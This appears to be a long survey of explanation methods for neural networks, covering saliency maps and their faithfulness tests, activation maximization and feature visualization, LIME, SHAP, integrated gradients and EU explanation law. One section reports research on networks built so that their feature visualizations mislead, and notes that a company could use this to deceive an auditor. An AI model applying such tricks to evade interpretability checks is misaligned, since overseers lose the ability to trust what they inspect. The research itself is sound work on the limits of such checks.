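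Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat almost invisibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability of more than 99.99% and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They count this as robustness, and the map may correctly show where the remaining support for "boxer" lies. But it doesn't show that the probability of "boxer" is almost zero, or explain why the network predicted an airliner.

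The Grad-CAM paper also tested whether people could tell which class a map was for, by asking 43 online workers which of two objects it depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give about 50%, so even the better result is modest.

Samek and colleagues instead tested the maps against the network itself. If a map correctly ranks the regions of an image by importance, destroying the top-ranked regions should quickly lower the class score. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random values, starting with the most important. After each of *L* steps they recorded the score *f*, and then averaged the drops:

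$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

$x^{(k)}$ is the image after *k* replacements, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all images. If a score of 10 falls to 7, 4 and 3 in three steps, the drops are 0, 3, 6 and 7, and their average is 4. A worse ranking that lowers the score to 9, 8 and 5 has an average drop of 2.

They tested 5,040 images from each of three datasets, replacing 15.7% of each image over 100 steps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from the same group, produced the best maps. It divides the score among the neurons of each layer in proportion to their contributions. Deconvolutional networks came second and gradient maps came last, doing worse than a random order on one dataset of scenes.

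Gradients can do badly on this test without being wrong, because they describe tiny changes and the test makes large ones. The test therefore favours methods that divide up the whole score. Samek and colleagues acknowledge the difference, and suggest that gradients did especially badly on the scenes because those images came from a different source than the network's training data.

Deleting pixels by replacing them with squares of random noise produces a photograph unlike anything in the training set. Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether the score falls because an important feature is gone or because the noise confuses the network. Comparing the result with a random deletion order helps, since both orders introduce noise, but noise on a dog's face may lower the score more than noise on the sky, both because it removes an important feature and because it confuses the network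 more.

Covering part of an image is an older version of the same idea. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability drop sharply and changed the prediction to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest filter in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct class most. So a picture of what activates the strongest filter can be a poor explanation of the output.

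Selvaraju and colleagues used such occlusion maps as a reference for faithfulness. The rank correlation with them was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Grad-CAM was more faithful by this measure, as Selvaraju and colleagues concluded, but its correlation was still weak.

A more practical way to test a map is to act on what it suggests. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network often mistook female doctors for nurses. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The maps correctly suggested checking for gender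 bias, although the errors and image counts could have revealed it without them.

### Saliency maps in 2026

Such maps are still common in medical imaging. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024. Of these, 305 relied on post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training. Visual maps such as Grad-CAM were the largest group, with 163 studies. Only 193 studies validated their explanations in any way, and 10 of those relied on quantitative measures.

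Dentistry is similar. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) counted 76 uses of an explanation method in 61 studies of dental images, 36 of them Grad-CAM. Fifty-six of the studies checked whether the highlighted area was anatomically plausible, usually by eye, but none tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

In a more careful recent study, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) used Grad-CAM to check that a small network recognised signs from the hand rather than the background. They gradually blurred pixels in 200 test images, in the order each method ranked them, and measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability, which is lower when the probability falls faster. The area was 0.081 for Grad-CAM's ranking and 0.211 for a random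 order. For Grad-CAM++, a variant whose maps were sharper and fitted the fingers more tightly, it was 0.110. They concluded that the sharper maps were less faithful because the network used evidence from the whole hand.

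## Images made to excite a neuron: activation maximization, 2009 to 2017

A saliency map describes a network's response to one photograph. To find out what a single neuron detects in general, researchers used activation maximization. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), a few months before Baehrens and colleagues posted their explanation vectors.

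Researchers could already inspect a network's first layer by drawing each neuron's weights as an image, which often showed a stroke or an edge. This doesn't work for deeper layers, because their weights connect neurons to other neurons instead of to pixels. One alternative is to collect the training images that activate a neuron most. But Erhan and colleagues pointed out that it is unclear how many images to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each one matters. They therefore searched among all possible images:

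$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} h(x)$$

Here *h* is the neuron's activation, and ρ fixes the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without this limit, the search could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. For a first-layer neuron with two inputs and weights of 3 and 4, the best input of norm 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which is the weights divided by 5. Deeper neurons have no such direct solution, so Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, repeatedly moved them along the gradient, and rescaled the image after every step.

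They tried this on networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of nature photographs. To their surprise, most of the nine random starts for a given neuron led to roughly the same picture, and each picture mainly activated its own neuron. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, however, different starts gave different results. They suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

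### Class images in 2013

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a network that classified full-sized photographs. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty on large pixel values:

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Simonyan and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed and started from an image of zeros. They had trained the network on photographs with the average photograph subtracted, so the image of zeros represented that average, and they added the average back at the end.

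For the four-pixel dog classifier, the best image is the list of weights divided by 2λ. If λ is 0.1, its pixels are 7.5, 6.5, 10.5 and 0, five times the gradient. A saliency map and a class image therefore contain the same pattern in a linear classifier, but they differ in a deep network, where the gradient changes with the image.

The formula uses the score before softmax, so the search can't succeed merely by making the other classes unlikely. The resulting images often combined several aspects of a class's appearance.

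### Fooling images

An image can score highly without being recognisable. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps the ones that make the network more confident. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced images that looked like static but that a network for handwritten digits classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

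A network trained on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over its 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune then evolved regular patterns, with symmetry and repetition, instead of separate pixels. The median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations, but people couldn't tell what most of the images were meant to show. Gradient ascent also produced images that fooled the network.

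The regular patterns had some features of their classes, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball" and a grid of buttons for "remote control". A classifier only has to tell its classes apart, so a few distinctive details can produce a high score even if the object's overall shape is missing. A fooling image therefore shows what maximises the score, but it is a poor guide to how the network classifies photographs.

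A gradient search over raw pixels usually ends in fine-grained noise, probably in part because many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the score. If a linear score has 3,072 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, moving every input by 1 in the right direction raises the score by 307, but nobody would notice the change on a scale from 0 to 255. *Feature Visualization* also attributes the noise partly to pooling and convolutions that skip positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but says that nobody fully understands the noise.

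### Making the images readable

Researchers responded by adding a few kinds of constraints that favour images resembling photographs. Most now use "feature visualization" to mean activation maximization with such constraints.

The simplest constraints favour smoothness. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new constraints, including a slight blur. Another constraint penalises total variation, the differences between neighbouring pixels. For example, the squared differences in a row of pixels with values 0, 10, 0, 10 add up to 300, while those in 0, 3, 6, 9 add up to 27. With this penalty, the search selects the gradual row unless the jagged one raises the activation by much more. Both methods suppress real edges along with the noise, because edges are also sharp differences.

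Jitter partly avoids this problem by shifting the image a few pixels in a random direction before each step. Noise that excites a neuron tends to depend on exact pixel positions, so it stops exciting the neuron when the image moves, while an eye or a wheel still does. SmoothGrad uses similar reasoning when it averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. *Feature Visualization* used a longer sequence of random changes at each of 2,560 steps: a shift of up to 16 pixels, a resize of up to 5%, a rotation of up to 5 degrees, and another shift of up to 8 pixels. It also represented the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves and slowed changes to the fine ones.

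Jitter first appeared in the work that made these images famous. In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published *Inceptionism*, which started the search from a photograph and amplified whatever a chosen layer already detected in it. Two weeks later they released the code as DeepDream. The method maximises the sum of the layer's squared activations. The derivative of *a*² is 2*a*, so a neuron with an activation of 5 influences each change to the image five times as strongly as an equally sensitive neuron with an activation of 1. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each step makes it look more like one, until a detailed bird appears. Their network had been trained mostly on images of animals, so it produced many animals in pictures of the sky.

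*Inceptionism* also reports a more practical result. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of dumbbells, each dumbbell had a muscular arm attached. They suggested that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. A saliency map might have revealed the same association, but only if somebody had picked a photograph of a dumbbell with an arm and noticed that the map highlighted the arm.

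The strongest constraint is a second network that has learned to produce realistic images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator *G* that turns a list of numbers *y*, called a code, into an image. They searched for the best code instead of the best pixels:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert$$

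The gradient flows from the neuron back through the image and the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. The resulting images look almost like photographs. They are best when the generator has learned to invert the features of the network under study, and worse for networks with a different design.

Realism also makes the images harder to interpret. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues argue that if an image for the lawn mower neuron contains grass, the neuron has probably learned to respond to grass. But a generator trained on photographs may have learned that lawn mowers stand on grass, and could add it even if the neuron does not respond to it. They report evidence that the overall structure of their images does not come from the generator. *Feature Visualization* warns that with a learned generator it may be unclear which parts of an image come from the network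 under study and which from the generator. The noise in images made without a generator comes entirely from the network.

A single image can also miss part of what a neuron detects, as with the neuron for dog fur that at first seemed to detect dogs' heads. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) started the search from different real images, with limited success according to *Feature Visualization*, which instead made several images at once and rewarded them for being different. To compare their textures, it computed for each image how strongly every pair of filters *i* and *j* was active in the same places:

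$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} A^i_{xy} A^j_{xy}$$

The search then maximised the activations while keeping these tables of numbers as dissimilar as possible between images. This produced several kinds of ball for one neuron, and cats, foxes and cars for another. No single label fits a neuron like the second, which researchers call polysemantic. Rewarding difference can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, merely to set the images apart.

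Each of these constraints reflects someone's judgement about what a good image looks like. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) makes this objection, describing the constraints as an interpretation made before anyone looks at the picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best images, and found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the neuron. So a picture might be clear more because the settings were tuned well than because it explains the neuron well.

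### Testing the images on people

If an image explains what a neuron detects, it should help people predict how the neuron will respond to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. Participants looked at reference images for one feature map, either synthetic images made with the 2017 method or real photographs that activated the feature map strongly or weakly. They then saw two new photographs and were asked to choose the one that activated it strongly.

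In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered faster with photographs. The gap was larger in a second experiment, where 23 participants were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. People who knew about such networks did no better than those who didn't, and choosing feature maps that looked especially clear made no significant difference.

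The test images were also photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how networks respond to natural images, which seems right. But their task doesn't test the main advantage that *Feature Visualization* claims for synthetic images, that they separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. Someone who wrongly believes that a neuron detects dogs' whole faces, when it detects only their eyes, will still choose the right photograph nearly every time.

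Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part of the image. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible, and participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knew that the unit detected eyes, for example, should choose the copy with the eyes visible.

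With 50 online participants in each group, accuracy was 67% with synthetic images and between 66% and 67% with the alternatives, including plain photographs. Participants who saw no reference images still scored 60%, and always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored about 63%. Synthetic images therefore helped participants identify causes a little, but had no clear advantage over the alternatives. The square patches were fairly crude, since a patch often covers more than one feature, and a more precise intervention might give a different result.

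Both studies used a network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than the 2014 network. Participants were about 80% accurate with photographs, and again did better with them than with synthetic images in every network where the researchers compared the two.

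They also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy with synthetic images then fell almost to chance. Photographs at the 99th percentile still activate a unit very strongly, so the synthetic images gave participants little idea of how a unit responds to most photographs.

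### Networks that display the wrong picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, went further and built networks whose visualizations had nothing to do with their normal behaviour. They began with two units of InceptionV1, one for feathers, with activation *F*, and one for doughnuts, with activation *D*. They then trained a small classifier *E* to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for any image that occurs during a visualization search, including the random noise at the start. With a large constant *k*, the new unit in effect computes

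$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1-E))$$

Suppose *k* is 100. On a photograph of a feather with *F* = 8 and *D* = 1, the first term is max(0, −99) = 0 and the second is 8, so the unit behaves like the feather unit. During a visualization search *E* is 0, so the second term disappears and the search produces a doughnut. A similar circuit could make the search produce the Mona Lisa. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

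A second trick, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added units that stay inactive at the levels photographs produce. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of another network then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change. A company could use such tricks to deceive an auditor who relied on visualizations, although it would need full control over the network.

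Most networks are not deliberately built to mislead, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They generated an image for each class and compared its activations in every layer with those of photographs from the same class. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a generated cat image were no more similar to those for cat photographs than the activations for photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

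Some difference is unsurprising, because synthetic images have unnatural colours and textures, which early layers respond to. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but argue that the middle layers, which detect parts of objects, should respond to a synthetic cat much as they do to a real one. Because they tested only class units in the last layer, their result is weaker evidence about neurons in the middle of the network, whose images depend on fewer layers.

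They also proved a limit on what any such image can guarantee. Suppose somebody knows the inputs that give a function its highest and lowest values, as well as the values themselves, and wants to predict its value elsewhere. Consider two functions on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$f(x) = x^{100}, \qquad g(x) = 1 - (1-x)^{100}$$

The functions *f* and *g* both keep rising from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, so a perfect visualization would give the same result for both. But at *x* = 0.5, *f* is almost 0 and *g* is almost 1. The safest prediction for either function is 0.5, which is wrong by about half the full range. Geirhos and colleagues show that the same problem affects neural networks in general, and that only very restrictive assumptions remove it, such as that the function is a straight line with a single input.

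This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that visualizations are uninformative about the networks people actually train. Participants in the first human study did much better than chance. The result does mean that a claim about a neuron needs evidence besides its visualization.

### Variable names

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Feature Visualization*, had already responded to this kind of doubt a few months before *Don't trust your eyes* appeared. During his February 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, an audience member asked about the images in his diagrams. Olah (2023) replied that they were "just variable names". A programmer reading code finds "wheel detector" more helpful than "unit 447", but the name doesn't determine what the code does. In a neural network, Olah said, the weights are the code. They define a car detector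 in terms of detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, each of which can be examined in the same way, back to the pixels if necessary.

This answers the fooling circuit well. Anyone who read the weights leading into the deceptive unit would find the doughnut unit and a classifier that switches between two pathways, and would have reason to distrust the picture. It answers the human studies less completely, because a misleading name can also mislead someone reading the weights. If a "wheel detector" really responds to any dark circle, the weights into the car detector will seem to make sense for the wrong reason. Tracing every unit back to the pixels would expose the mistake, but Olah acknowledged that this takes a lot of work. He also said that the images provide certain kinds of causal evidence, a somewhat stronger claim than the comparison suggests. For anyone who wants to be confident,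 he recommended further tests, giving the study of curve detectors as an example.

Both sides accept that feature visualization has limits. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and combining them with other methods. *Feature Visualization* had already said in 2017 that the technique would never give a fully satisfactory understanding on its own.

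### Newer methods, 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the 2009 method almost unchanged. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses the same gradient search, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a newer variant as a step in explaining predictions in words. That variant keeps the strength of each wave in the image fixed at a natural level and changes only the waves' positions. Both methods search for a maximum, so the limit that Geirhos and colleagues proved applies to both.

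Other work replaces the image generator of 2016 with diffusion models, the kind of network behind many current image generators, and searches for a prompt whose image excites the neuron. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that a prompt cannot capture everything in an image and that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases. It proposes a method, EnergyDPS, to avoid both problems. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, remain cautious about feature visualization as a whole. They cite *Don't trust your eyes* as evidence that feature visualizations can look compelling but be only weakly connected to the network's computation, and they say the same of saliency maps.

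## LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients: the explainable-AI boom

Activation maximization shows what a neuron responds to in general, but someone whose loan application a computer has rejected wants an explanation of that one decision. Around 2016, demand for such explanations turned a small research topic into a large field, explainable AI (XAI). Its three best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, are all attribution methods and appeared between February 2016 and May 2017.

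### Demand from users, the military and the law

By 2016 deep networks had moved from research competitions into products such as photo search and translation, and doctors were testing them on medical images. Concern about opaque software extended beyond deep learning. Wang and colleagues begin their review with a report by the American news organisation ProPublica that COMPAS, a program for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. By 2024, they found more than 200,000 results for "explainable AI" on Google Scholar.

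DARPA, the US military's research agency, planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to produce accurate models that were easier to explain, and explanations that would help users understand AI systems, manage them and trust them only when appropriate. In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021), David Gunning, who had set up the programme, and three colleagues concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. Users preferred decisions that came with explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of interpreting an explanation could even make them perform worse.

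The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people rights over automated decisions about them. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that year that these rights amounted to a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the binding articles require only "meaningful information about the logic involved", and that a right to an explanation of a specific decision appears only in a recital, an introductory passage without binding force.

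In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice largely supported a right to an explanation of automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a contract to a customer in Austria after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of how the check had used their personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. This is close to the sensitivity analysis that Klimasauskas proposed for credit applications in 1991.

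The EU AI Act's *Article 86* is more explicit. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and that significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026. A month earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had left it unchanged but postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Because the right depends on that classification, people probably can't use it before then.

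Neither law prescribes a method. An attribution might help explain the "main elements" of a decision, but it can't explain the system's role, such as whether an official could have overruled the system.

### LIME: a simple model around one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). Even a complicated model may be nearly linear close to one input, so LIME fits a linear model there and uses its coefficients as the explanation. It fits a new model for each prediction, whereas the stand-in classifier of 2010 had to imitate the original on every input. LIME needs only the original model's outputs, so it works with any classifier.

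The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels, known as superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed. For images, "removed" means greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy, and give the copies closest to the original the most weight.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which parts are present, using no more than a fixed number of parts, for example ten.

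In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *f* is the original model, *z* is an altered copy of the input *x*, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of *x* remain in the copy. *D* is the distance between *x* and *z*, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The last term, Ω, rules out models that use too many parts.

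Suppose a classifier flags a message as a complaint only if it contains both "refund" and "late". The output is 1 for the original message and 0 if either word or both are missing. Give the original a weight of 1, the copies with one word missing 0.5 each, and the copy with both missing 0.25. With a constant term included, the best linear fit is

$$g = -0.44 + 0.67 \times \text{refund} + 0.67 \times \text{late}$$

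The two words correctly get equal credit. But for the original message the linear model gives 0.89 instead of 1, because no linear formula can reproduce a rule that needs both words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by training classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten known words for any review. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words on average. The 2010 method with its Parzen stand-in recovered far fewer, probably because the stand-in could not imitate a classifier with so many inputs. The test favours LIME because half of the classifiers were linear in the words, as LIME's explanations are, but LIME also did well on decision trees.

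A more practical test used a popular dataset of online discussions about Christianity and atheism. One classifier was 94.0% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of these accidental words was less accurate on the original data (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%).

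Online workers with no expertise in machine learning were good at comparing explanations of the two classifiers and picking the one that worked better on the web pages, although ordinary test accuracy favoured the other. Workers also improved the worse classifier by deleting words that looked irrelevant, in three rounds of under four minutes each. Its reliance on irrelevant words was a real fault, and many researchers had published classifiers trained on the same data without noticing it.

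The paper's best-known experiment used a deliberately flawed classifier. The researchers trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. As intended, it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

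| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have spotted the snow on a second look. Snow also suits LIME unusually well because it fills whole patches of a photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a contrary example, a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No combination of patches can explain that prediction, because the tone is everywhere in the picture. Later accounts often leave out that the classifier was built to fail. Wang and colleagues, for example, present the classifier's failure as something Ribeiro and colleagues had observed, and list it among the reasons explainable AI is needed.

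### SHAP: sharing out the credit

In the complaint example, LIME's coefficients depended on the weights given to the four copies. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argued that such weights should follow from stated principles rather than intuition. Their method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), takes its principles from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its members.

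The members here are the input features. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are known, and let *M* be the number of features. The credit for feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the output when feature *i* is added to the set *S*. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* when all the features are added in random order. A feature's credit is therefore the average change in the output when it is added, taken over all possible orders.

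The complaint classifier computes the logical AND of two inputs, which makes the sum short. If "refund" arrives first, the output stays at 0, because "late" is still missing. If it arrives second, the output rises from 0 to 1. Each order has a probability of one half:

$$\phi_{\text{refund}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

"Late" also gets one half, and the two credits add up to the full output of 1.

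If the classifier instead flags a message that contains *either* word (logical OR), the word added first raises the output to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each word again gets one half. SHAP therefore gives the same explanation under AND and OR for a message that contains both words. But deleting one word removes the flag only under AND, so a customer trying to avoid the complaints department would need to know which rule applied.

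Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already used Shapley values to explain predictions in 2010. Lundberg and Lee added a theorem about all methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, a class that includes LIME. They proved that, within this class, only Shapley values satisfy three properties together. The numbers add up to the model's output (local accuracy), a missing feature gets zero (missingness), and a feature's number does not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever other features are present (consistency).

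Computing the values exactly takes a run of the model for every subset of features, which is more than a million runs for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee found a shortcut by going back to LIME. If a copy of the input keeps *k* of the *M* parts, and the regression gives it the weight

$$\pi = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

then the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, provided every subset is included. In practice, users run the model on a sample of subsets. The weight is infinite when *k* is 0 or *M*, which forces the linear model to match the original on the complete input and the empty one. In the AND example, the constant must therefore be 0 and the two coefficients must add up to 1. The best fit to the two copies with one word missing is then one half each.

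These weights are also quite different from LIME's. With ten parts, a copy that keeps either nine parts or only one has a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. Because an almost empty input counts as much as an almost complete one, the explanation is no longer local in LIME's sense.

Lundberg and Lee also asked online participants to divide credit in two short stories. In one, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. When a patient has both, the first symptom counted adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so SHAP averages the two and gives each symptom a credit of 1. In the other story, three men together earned 5 dollars because the best of them had answered five questions correctly, while the others had answered four and none. SHAP gives them 3, 2 and 0 dollars respectively. The participants' answers agreed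 much better with SHAP than with LIME or a third method, DeepLIFT. This is evidence that people find SHAP's division fair when they already understand the rule, but it doesn't show that the numbers would help them discover a rule they don't know.

### Integrated gradients: adding up the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, kept the gradient but addressed its main weakness, which had troubled explanation vectors since 2010. Their example is a network with one input and one ReLU:

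$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. *x* is the only input, and changing it from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Yet the gradient at *x* = 2 is 0, which wrongly suggests that *x* doesn't matter. Small changes in *x* have no effect there because the function has levelled off, which is called saturation.

Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at all the points between a baseline $x'$, which stands for the absence of any signal, and the actual input *x*. For images the baseline is usually black. The attribution of feature *i* is

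$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the difference between *f*(2) = 1 and *f*(0) = 0.

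The same calculation solves the problem with the sigmoid model from 2010, $p = \text{sigmoid}(2x_1 - x_2)$, whose gradient was almost zero at the point (5, 1). Starting from a baseline of (0, 0), where $p$ is 0.5, integrated gradients gives 0.5554 to the first feature and −0.0555 to the second. These add up to the rise in $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9999. The ratio between the two features is now 10 to −1, compared with 2 to −1 for the gradient, because the first feature is five times as far from its baseline as the second.

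A computer approximates the integral by averaging over discrete steps. In the ReLU example, five equal steps give 0.8 and 101 steps give 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, although a translation system needed up to 1,000. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in the output and using more steps if they don't. Computing a few hundred gradients is still fast compared with LIME, which took about ten minutes per prediction on Google's Inception network in 2016.

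#### Axioms instead of tests

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method by its mathematical properties, because they did not trust the available tests. When a deletion test of the kind that Samek and colleagues used gives a bad result, the attribution method may be wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, or the altered images may be too unnatural. They found no test that could separate these causes. Instead they listed axioms, properties that any attribution method should have:

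- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients fail this in the ReLU example. Conversely, a feature that the function ignores gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.
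- **Linearity:** if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry:** two features that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal attributions.

Other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy the first four properties, but the straight line is the only single path that always satisfies symmetry.

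Implementation invariance was the main objection to two rival methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. Both pass the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer. Wang and colleagues note that a common variant of LRP amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient. DeepLIFT compares every neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input, and divides up the difference. This also solves the saturation problem, since the change from 0 to 2 counts as one large step. But the result can depend on how the network is wired. Take these two networks:

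$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

For any input, the two networks give the same output. For (3, 1), that output is 1. With a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's basic rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the left network but 2 and −1 for the right one. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

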